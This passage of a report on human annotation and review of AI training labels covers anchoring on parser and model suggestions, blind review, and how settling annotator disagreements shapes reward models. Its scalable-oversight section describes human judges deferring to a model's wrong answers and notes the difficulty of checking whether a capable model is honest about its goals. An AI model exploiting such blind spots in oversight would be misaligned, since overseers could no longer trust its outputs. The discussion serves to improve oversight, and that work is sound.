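Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured this using grammatical annotation in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Their annotators mark each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the type of relation between the two. To save time, such projects usually have a program called a parser draft the analysis, which a person then corrects. In one example, the draft treats "help" in "you need help" as a verb, and the reviewer changes it to a noun that is the object of "need".

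In the experiment, five MIT students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The students had trained for two months and then spent five months on similar work. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned each student a different job. One analysed the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed that analysis. A third reviewed a draft from the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed one from the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether a draft came from a person or a program. The fifth student compared the finished versions wherever they differed, also without knowing their source.

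The researchers then scored both parsers, using each finished version as an answer key. Each score is the share of words for which the parser found both the right dependency and the right relation.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human draft | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Reviewed Turbo draft | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| Reviewed RBG draft | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The two parsers are equally good when a person drafted the key, but each looks clearly better when the key began as its own draft. Turbo's apparent errors then fall by 39%, from 17.71% of words to 10.84%. Turbo also gains about two points when the key began as RBG's draft, because the parsers make some of the same choices and reviewers don't change them.

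These higher scores are a concern because the student judges' preferences suggest that the reviewers accepted some analyses that were worse than the human ones. Where the human-based and Turbo-based versions differed, the judges preferred the human-based one 62% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of label. They preferred it to the RBG-based version 57% to 61% of the time, though for parts of speech this could be chance. The loss of quality is smaller than the jump in scores, however. For 444 of the nearly 7,000 words, the human-based and Turbo-based versions disagreed about which other word the word depended on. The judges preferred the human-based version for about 284 of these and the Turbo-based version for about 160, a net loss of 124 words.

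Most of the damage came from choices that only one parser had made. When a reviewer approved a Turbo analysis that differed from both RBG's and the human version, judges preferred the human version 79% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had made the same choice, judges preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the parts on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

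Reviewers may also defer to colleagues. In this experiment, reviewers changed only about 5% of the words in the human drafts. In a separate test on newspaper sentences, two students working from scratch disagreed on about 12% of words. The texts differed, but learners' essays full of grammatical mistakes are unlikely to be easier than newspaper prose. Anchoring probably explains part of the gap, and part may be reviewers reasonably accepting choices they would not have made themselves.

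### Checking what an AI suggests

Reviewers now check AI suggestions in many kinds of data work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure shown above each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored people on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

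People judged about two-thirds of the seven suggestions correctly. Accepting all of them would have scored 43% and rejecting all of them 57%, so the participants did some checking, but not much. Their success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for valid emissions values, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing a technical distinction, and only 21% of people got it right.

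Much of what looks like deference may be ignorance of the rules, because a reviewer who does not understand a rule has no basis for rejecting a suggestion. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, since every participant saw suggestions when reading the tables.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, which suggests that effort was not the main problem, although the bonus was only 75 pence. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, the more sceptical ones were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so it does not show that telling reviewers to distrust the AI would help.

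Anchoring is harder to notice when there is no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Most excerpts were about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw suggestions from a language model and others saw none. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels significantly towards the model's. Models graded against these assisted labels scored significantly higher, just as the parsers had. About 12% of answers to simple comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups, so people who followed the suggestions had apparently still read the text.

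Preference labels are often subjective. When two careful researchers would disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, a reviewer can honestly justify approving almost any label, so approval is weak evidence of which label the reviewer would have chosen.

Suggestions can also greatly improve labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to label tweets as supporting government measures, opposing them, merely mentioning them, or unrelated to them. Students without suggestions matched the experts' labels on 71% of the test tweets. A group that saw suggestions from a fixed model matched them on 91%, and its members agreed with one another far more.

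But the suggestions on those test tweets were 97% correct, because the tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion on the test tweets would have scored 97%, so the group's own judgement made its score slightly worse. The test shows that good suggestions help untrained people, but it included too few bad ones to show whether the students would catch them. More reassuringly, the group accepted 73% of all suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so there is no sign that they were becoming less critical.

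### Why a high agreement rate can be bad news

Suppose annotators get 10% of items wrong, and a reviewer who reads carefully corrects 80% of those errors without introducing new ones. The reviewer changes 8% of the labels, so the reviewer and annotators agree on 92% of items, and 2% of items are still wrong. Now suppose the reviewer gets busy, reads only half the items and approves the rest. The reviewer then changes 4% of the labels, so agreement rises to 96%, and 6% of items stay wrong.

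In general, if annotators are wrong on a share $e$ of items and the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the errors, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - ec, \qquad \text{errors left} = e(1-c) = \text{agreement} - (1-e)$$

If the annotators' accuracy stays the same, each extra percentage point of agreement leaves another percentage point of errors in the data. But annotators who had halved their error rate to 5% would also reach 96% agreement with a careful reviewer, and only 1% of items would stay wrong. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether annotators are making fewer errors or reviewers are missing more.

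It becomes more informative if the second person labels the item without seeing the first label. The last column of the table assumes that items have two possible labels, that the second person also mislabels 10% of the items they read, that the two people's mistakes are independent, and that the second person guesses on items they don't read.

| Items the second person reads | Agreement when the first label is visible | Errors left after that review | Agreement when the first label is hidden |
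|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | 2% | 82% |
| Half | 96% | 6% | 66% |
| None | 100% | 10% | 50% |

Laziness raises agreement when the reviewer can see the first label and lowers it when the label is hidden. A manager who sees hidden-label agreement fall from 82% to 66% therefore knows that something is wrong. But agreement may not fall if the annotator and reviewer take the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

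This problem appears in the published figures of older grammar projects. As Berzak and colleagues point out, annotators in one well-known project agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The project's researchers took the higher figure as a sign of better work. Some of the increase may have come from better work, but two annotators who leave the same output unchanged will agree even where it is wrong.

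### Confirmation bias in scalable oversight

Many proposals for supervising capable AI have a person judge an answer the AI has already given. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this when they know the model is usually right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Their first study gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language). The researchers chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly when asked directly. Participants recorded a guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by copying the model's direct answers,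 which were right 75% of the time.

The average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their estimates moved less when the model was wrong, which shows that questioning it helped somewhat. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. In another 20, the model happened to argue for the right answer when they questioned it.

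Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, somewhat like a one-round debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the other half's 69%. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, and the researchers asked them to spend about twenty minutes researching each question online. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as those who got it scored 73% and the others scored 74%.

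Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true in the second wave of the study, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of the model's claims became more confident in its conclusion. This may also have happened to the reviewer in the file-opening example, who ran Answer A again before approving the label, a test A would have passed with or without the security hole.

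Deferring to the model was sensible for each participant, who was less likely than the model to be right. But it defeats the purpose of review for the organisation, which already has the model's answer and is paying for a judgement that might differ. This conflict gets worse as models improve. If the model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who always agrees with it will have an excellent record but never catch an error.

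Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model beat both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

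Hiding the model's answer may not fully remove the bias, because a judge can often guess what the model would claim. For example, someone judging whether a capable model is telling the truth about its own goals knows what the model will say, and may also know which verdict their employer hopes for.

### Annotators who learn what the reviewer wants

Annotators also defer upwards, to reviewers and clients. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies where people label images. Their fieldwork suggested that biased labels came from the interests and priorities of people above the annotators, who handed down categories that were sometimes arbitrary. Earlier research had mostly blamed the annotators' own views. Most people at the companies treated the categories as natural and the labelling as a technical matter. In that setting,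 an annotator who thinks a category fits badly is likely to use it anyway. Fieldwork at two companies cannot show how often annotators change a label they believe is right, but it helps explain why few would describe what they do as deferring.

The company wants some of this deference. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025), which draws on experience of running a large project, gives the example of outlining streets in aerial photographs. The edge between street and pavement is often a blurry grey strip, and many different outlines would be acceptable. For such tasks the guide describes an arrangement called "Redo Until Accepted", in which a single annotator redoes the work until a subject expert is satisfied with it. According to the guide, annotators become extremely good at the task after a few rounds of feedback, and some can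 soon become reviewers themselves.

This works well if the expert's preference is the standard, but it is riskier if the question has a correct answer that the expert might get wrong. The same guide warns against telling annotators too much. Suppose astronomers suspect, but have not tested, that some kind of solar activity is more common in the Sun's northern hemisphere. If annotators hear this, they may start to label unclear cases by location, and the dataset will appear to confirm the theory it was supposed to test.

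Pay strengthens annotators' habit of deferring to reviewers, because whoever decides what to accept also decides what the annotator earns. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), the seven in-house annotators earned an hourly wage, but the 40 external ones were paid only for each conversation the project accepted, and weak work could be rejected or sent back to be redone.

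Suppose a reviewer favors short code too much and wrongly overrules a good annotator on 10% of pairs. In the first month, the two agree on the other 90%. By the third month, the annotator has learned to choose the shorter answer on such pairs, so the two agree on every pair. The final labels are the same in both months because the reviewer's choice always stands. But the records no longer contain the hundreds of disagreements that a manager could have investigated in the first month. The annotator's accuracy score, which the operation calculates from the reviewer's corrections, has risen from 90% to 100%.

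An annotator's score would also rise if they were really improving. Managers can tell the difference by keeping the labels that annotators gave before review and having the top tier judge a sample of the same items from scratch. If the annotator agrees more and more with the reviewer but not with the top tier, the annotator is learning the reviewer's habits. Moving annotators to a new reviewer is a test that takes less work. If an annotator's score drops sharply after the move, it probably reflected the old reviewer's taste. Neither method reveals a habit that everyone in the operation shares.

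### Hiding the first answer

The most direct remedy is to hide the first person's label from the second. The best evidence on whether this is worth the extra effort comes from medicine. Researchers who combine the results of many clinical trials copy numbers from each trial's report, a step called data extraction. Either one person does this and another checks it, or two people do it independently and then compare their results.

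Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, compared checked and independent extraction on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. A separate pair of people used each method, the four took turns at the different roles, and the researchers compared both sets of results with a reference dataset. According to the summary in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), checked extraction produced about 22% more errors in relative terms, but independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The choice of method made no significant difference to the medical conclusions.

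Each pair resolved its internal disagreements, yet the two finished datasets matched on only 28% of the data. Two people can therefore reach a consensus that differs widely from another careful pair's.

This was a pilot with four people, and Mathes and colleagues found no other study that had compared the two methods. A larger trial has since found a smaller benefit. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues randomised 26 pairs of people to use different methods on different studies. Checked extraction took about 90 minutes per study and independent extraction took 142, and both had error rates of about 17%. The final analysis put the rates at 16% for ordinary checking and 15% for independent work. On a typical form of 121 items, independent extraction would therefore get roughly one more item right and take nearly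 an hour longer.

In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a trial with 100 postgraduate students, double-checking by a second person reduced errors, but the error rate remained high.

Blind review probably helps more with preference labels than with data extraction. Someone checking an extracted number can look it up in the trial report, which limits how far the first answer can mislead them, but someone judging which of two answers is better usually has nothing to look up. No trial in this group compares blind with sighted review of preference labels, so this argument rests on the nature of the task.

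The confirmation bias study provides weak evidence of how useful independent answers are. Alongside the main experiment, ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they were right 73% of the time, about as often as people who had seen it. Their scores ranged widely, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main groups. The group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. But if the 73% figure is right and the person's mistakes are independent of the model's, the two would agree on 61.5% of questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. The organisation could trust those answers more and send the other 38.5% for adjudication. When a person has seen the model's answer and mostly agrees with it, their agreement is much less useful for deciding which answers to trust. In practice, the benefit of independence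 would be smaller than these figures imply, because hard questions tend to be hard for both the person and the model.

Labelling every item twice would double the cost of labelling, and resolving the disagreements would add to it. It is cheaper to let reviewers see the earlier label for most items and spot-check a random sample with blind labels. This only works if the software hides both the earlier label and the reviewer's approval from the person doing the check.

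### Planted errors and forms that demand a choice

Managers can also plant known errors to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. Suppose annotators made 100 real errors in a batch of 1,000 items, and the manager adds 100 items with planted errors. A careful reviewer catches 80 of the planted errors and corrects 80 real ones. If the reviewer caught the same share of both, those 80 corrections are 80% of the real errors, and about 20 remain. A reviewer who reads only half the items catches 40 planted errors and corrects 40 real ones, so the manager can estimate that about 60 remain.

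The estimate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted errors at the same rate as real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of typing mistakes and 31% of misapplied rules. Suppose a batch contains 100 misapplied rules and reviewers correct 31 of them. A manager who had planted only typing mistakes would assume a catch rate of 82% and conclude that about 7 errors remain, when 69 actually do. A manager in a hurry will tend to plant typing mistakes because they are easy to create, while a convincing misapplied rule takes an expert to write.

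There is less evidence that planted errors make people more careful. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested something close to this by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. People who saw three wrong suggestions first did no better on the remaining seven. But nobody told them those three were wrong, and reviewers who are told about each error they miss might well respond differently.

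Recording how long reviewers spend on each item is easier still, and *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, recommends it. Timings can expose a reviewer who approves work without opening it, but they are much less useful for finding one who reads the work and is persuaded by it. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong.

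The review form can discourage passive approval, though the evidence for this is the weakest. Berzak's reviewers had to act on every word, either deleting a mark on its line to approve the draft or writing a correction after the mark. Strong anchoring occurred despite this rule. It may have been worse without the rule, but the study had no comparison group.

A form can also discourage disagreement by making it too much work. Half the participants in the emissions experiment had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while accepting one took a single click. They rejected fewer suggestions overall, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. Requiring reviewers to supply the right answer therefore deters careless rejections but lets some real errors through. Whether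 to require it depends on which mistake does more harm. For a label that marks a dangerous answer as safe, a missed error is far worse than an unnecessary correction.

One way to avoid this imbalance is to make approving a label take as much work as rejecting it. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot-testing software from Singapore's government technology agency. An AI judge proposes a label for each chatbot answer, and the reviewer has to pick a label from the full list because there is no button for approving the AI's choice. The team intended this to reduce automatic agreement but has not tested whether it does. Reviewers still see the AI's label while they choose, so the main source of anchoring remains.

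The software then uses the reviewers' labels to measure how reliable each AI judge is. If reviewers favour the label they are shown, a judge similar to the one that proposed it will seem more reliable than it is, as Turbo did when Berzak's team scored it against corrected versions of its own drafts. Reviewers could instead choose a label before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the software could keep both their first and final answers. They may still change their minds, as most of Recchia's participants did after recording a first guess, but the team could test the judges against the first answers, which the AI's suggestion had not influenced.

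## Settling disagreements without erasing them

Blind review reveals disagreements that ordinary review would have hidden. Training usually needs one label per pair, so many operations settle every disagreement the same way, most often by majority vote. But annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because users want different things. A rule that removes mistakes will also remove real differences unless someone first works out why the annotators disagreed.

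### Six ways to settle a split

| Procedure | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Annotators make scattered, independent mistakes | A shared mistake wins, and minority views disappear |
| Senior decision | The senior person knows something the annotators don't | One person's taste becomes the standard |
| Discussion after independent labels | Each person noticed different evidence | The more confident person wins |
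| Repair of the question or guideline | Careful people read it in different ways | The new version no longer matches what users ask |
| Dropping the item | Nobody can settle it, and the dataset can do without it | Only easy items remain |
| Keeping every label | Users themselves differ | Mistakes stay in the data |

If three annotators each pick the better of two answers 84% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 93% of the time. The third annotator is needed only when the first two disagree, so this takes about 2.3 labels per pair on average. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of people prefer the other answer. The vote changes the labels in the same way, and the minority's share of the labels falls from 16% to 7%.

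Having a senior reviewer decide is quicker and works well in cases like the file-opening pair, where the researcher knew about a security hole that the others had missed. It works less well when experts are divided. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on mental health safety testing, found that experts disagreed because they started from different frameworks and norms. If a company made one of them the adjudicator, that person's framework would become the company's standard, perhaps without anyone choosing it.

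Reviewers should discuss an item only after everyone has recorded a label. Otherwise the first person to speak gives the others an answer to anchor on, and the company loses its only record of what they thought independently.

### Why annotators disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement and matches each with a remedy. Annotators who misunderstand the task or carry it out badly need training and quality control. If a guideline leaves room for interpretation, managers should rewrite it. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether an answer may quote such language to teach people about it. If annotators hold different values, the company has to deliberate about how to take those values into account.

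The item itself can also be ambiguous in a way that no general guideline would cover. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage.

These causes overlap. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, formed in 1963. The question is ambiguous, but someone from Sabah may also have strong views about which date should count. An adjudicator could remove the ambiguity by asking about the Federation of Malaya instead, which would make 1957 the only right answer. But users will still ask the original question, and the best reply probably gives both dates.

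*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of disagreement in two datasets of preference labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and noted every likely cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

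| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their method probably undercounts errors, though, because someone comparing two answers can see that one is longer but not that an annotator clicked the wrong button or stopped reading halfway. When three of the researchers labelled some of the causes independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

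### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test is to ask people to reconsider. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts, decide whether one text implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and said which explanations made sense. The researchers counted a label as a mistake if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation.

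In one pair, the first text gives 5 or 6 cents as a possible low price for newspaper preprints, and the second puts their price at up to $5. One annotator said that the first text implied the second, apparently misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected that label. Another labeled the texts contradictory and later came to doubt that label, although two colleagues found the explanation for it reasonable. The other two said that the first text doesn't establish a maximum price, and stood by this.

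By this test, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one mistaken label. After the researchers removed the mistakes, the average item still had 1.5 valid labels. The items came from a collection selected for disagreement, so ordinary data would probably contain fewer mistakes and less valid disagreement. The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, in addition to 26 for the first, which is too much for routine use but feasible on a sample. Some annotators may also have abandoned a sound label because they saw that everyone else disagreed.

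Having the same annotator label an item twice helps separate momentary slips from stable causes of disagreement. Chew and colleagues treat each label as the true answer plus the effects of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary slips. If an annotator gives a different label a week later, one of the labels was probably a slip. If the annotator gives the same unusual label again, the cause is stable. But someone who misreads the guideline and someone with unusual values will both repeat their answers, so repetition alone cannot distinguish them.

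Oesterling and colleagues try to find out what each annotator reacts to. For each person, they train a small model that predicts that person's labels from simple, readable rules, such as marking a conversation unsafe if the chatbot changes the subject after a false claim. They apply this method to DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some people's rules depended on whether the user had said something harmful. Those people had apparently judged the whole conversation, and a clearer instruction could fix that.

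Other annotators marked a response as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. Experts had labeled these responses safe, but the guideline did not specify whether changing the subject was enough. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot changed the subject to Mount Everest, Millennial annotators tended to call the response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The rules narrow down the cause of a disagreement, but a person still has to decide whether a rule reflects a misunderstanding or a legitimate view.

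Managers can also test their diagnosis of a disagreement by trying the remedy. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen (2023) measured ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of judgements, then added context to some items and had people deliberate about others. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% when people rated how similar two words were and by 25.7% when they rated how toxic online comments were. Deliberation reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity but only 11.2% for toxicity, perhaps because people's values matter more in judging toxicity. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other.

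### Settling factual disputes with evidence

When a question has one right answer, an adjudicator can insist on proof. *DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful way of doing this. Its benchmark has 410 tasks in which an AI agent answers a question from a folder of databases, documents and videos and returns a table. Software generated the tasks and reference answers, and at least two members of a panel of 11 experts checked each task and its answer.

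Each reviewer first solves the task alone, seeing only the question and the folder. They submit an answer with at least one piece of evidence, citing the file and the exact row, page or timestamp, and stating what the evidence supports. They also record how they interpreted the question, including its units and whether row order matters. The system then locks the answer.

The reviewer then sees the reference answer for the first time, judges whether it is correct and writes scoring rules for the task, such as how many decimal places must match. Colleagues' judgements stay hidden until the reviewer has locked this stage too.

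One task is to identify which frozen shareholdings trigger an alert. The shareholdings are listed in a database, but the threshold, 5% of a company's shares, appears only in a video. Suppose one reviewer had noted the threshold as 3% and another as 5%. Both would have to cite a timestamp, and replaying the video would settle the dispute regardless of who was more senior. Li and colleagues explicitly reject majority voting at this stage.

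A task passes only if every reviewer accepts the reference answer and they all write identical scoring rules. A missing review never counts as agreement. If reviewers disagree, they discuss the evidence, and someone in a separate role repairs the question, the files, the reference answer or the scoring rules, changing as little as possible. The same reviewers then check the new version independently. This process repeats until they agree, and the team removes any task it cannot repair.

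The recheck should catch repairs that introduce new faults, but it is weaker than the first round because the reviewers have already discussed the dispute and may have talked each other into the same misreading. A fresh reviewer would provide a better test.

The protocol also relies on facts that people can cite, and two people who disagree about how long an answer should be have no comparable facts. Dropping disputed preference labels also changes what a reward model learns, whereas a benchmark loses little when disputed items are removed.

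### What a reward model learns from settled splits

MultiPref includes two answers to the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One has 53 words and the other has 356. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short one, A, to the long one, B, and that the dataset contains thousands of similar pairs with three annotators each. The usual reward model learns a gap between the two scores that matches how often A wins in the labels. If A wins a share $p$ of the time, the gap settles at the log-odds:

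$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The true log-odds are $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. What the reward model learns depends on how the company settles the splits.

| What the company does | Share of final labels for A | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every label | 60% | 0.41 |
| Takes the majority | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Drops every split pair | 77.1% | 1.22 |
| Has a senior who favours A settle every split | 93.6% | 2.68 |
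| Has a senior who favours B settle every split | 21.6% | −1.29 |

All three annotators choose A on 21.6% of pairs and B on 6.4%, and they split on the other 72%. If a senior reviewer settles every split in favour of A, A wins 93.6% of pairs. The reward model then learns the same gap between A and B as it would for a question on which 94% of people agree, because the final labels don't show that this one was a matter of taste. With the same annotators but a senior who favours long answers, it learns that people prefer long answers.

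Hiring more annotators does not help if the company keeps using the majority vote. With five annotators per pair, A wins 68.3% of the votes and the gap rises to 0.77. As the number of annotators increased, A would come to win almost every vote and the gap would grow without limit.

Even an accurate reward gap does not guarantee that the language model will write short answers 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. In the standard formulation, the best trade-off multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely, the model writes A 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. Preserving disagreement in the labels therefore helps users only if the developer uses it later, such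 as by training the model to ask users how much detail they want.

### Training on the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to train on every annotator's label separately. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this with ordinary reward models, the models became less confident in general. But given one pair that had strongly divided annotators and one on which annotators had agreed, the models identified the disputed pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

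The same researchers therefore trained reward models that predict a range of opinions. One version gives each answer an average score and a spread. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose A's average is 0.3 higher than B's. If the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 2, the model predicts that 27% of people strongly prefer A and 18% strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it predicts that nearly everyone calls it a tie or slightly prefers A. An ordinary reward model would give the same gap in both cases.

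These models predicted annotators' choices about as well as ordinary ones and identified the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but a company that used these models to decide which items need several annotators would still misplace many of them.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses another difficulty with models that have an average and a spread. The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the ratio of the gap between their averages to the spread, so choices alone can't determine the scale. A gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 predicts that about 60% of people prefer A, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The paper adds rough quality labels, such as good, normal or bad, to set the scale. Another AI model can supply these labels cheaply, although its preferences then affect the scores.

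A developer can also model each annotator individually. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. One person's mixture might put 80% of the weight on a function that favours brevity and 20% on one that favours detail. The individual models then act as a simulated jury. The developer still has to combine the jury's votes, but can change the rule for doing so without collecting new labels.

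*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers striking evidence for using everyone's judgement. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI answers on five-point scales, with about three people rating each answer. Raters of the same answer disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using the same ratings processed in five ways.

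| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains a useful signal. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating leaves about three times as many as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity would discard around 85% of the answers. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, yet it worked almost as well as keeping everything, so using information from all the raters seems to have mattered more than preserving their disagreement.

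Classifiers, which sort text into categories, can use disagreement more directly. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out that a classifier already produces a probability for each category, so developers can train it to match the share of annotators who chose each one. These shares are called soft labels. If 60% of annotators called a comment sexist, the classifier should learn to assign that label a probability of 60%.

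*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels on Arabic comments. The classifiers matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they marked more comments as contested than the annotators had. They were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at recognising which comments were contested.

### Checking effort without demanding agreement

A company that keeps conflicting labels also keeps careless ones, so it needs another way to find careless annotators. Agreement is a poor test because it penalises people with unusual tastes and gives them a reason to adopt their reviewers' views. A better test is whether the annotator read the answers and had a reason for their choice.

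The Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) contains some of the information needed for such checks. It has 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of cases. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and an annotator prefers a religious reply to a secular one, explaining that they would want comfort from their faith. A manager can see from this explanation that the annotator understood both replies, even if every other annotator chose the secular one. The manager would learn much less from an annotator who writes "good answer" each time.

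Explaining a choice takes an annotator time, and a chatbot can write the explanation. But many people in the dataset labelled several conversations, so a manager could check whether each person's choices are consistent. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers may be reliable even if everybody else disagrees.

Another possible check is how much of the text annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They excluded the 1.9% of trials in which someone had uncovered less than a tenth of the words, whichever answer that person chose. Pairs of annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who agreed (57% against 58%), and had read slightly more slowly. Removing people who disagreed would therefore have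 removed many careful readers. Several participants complained that the method slowed them down.

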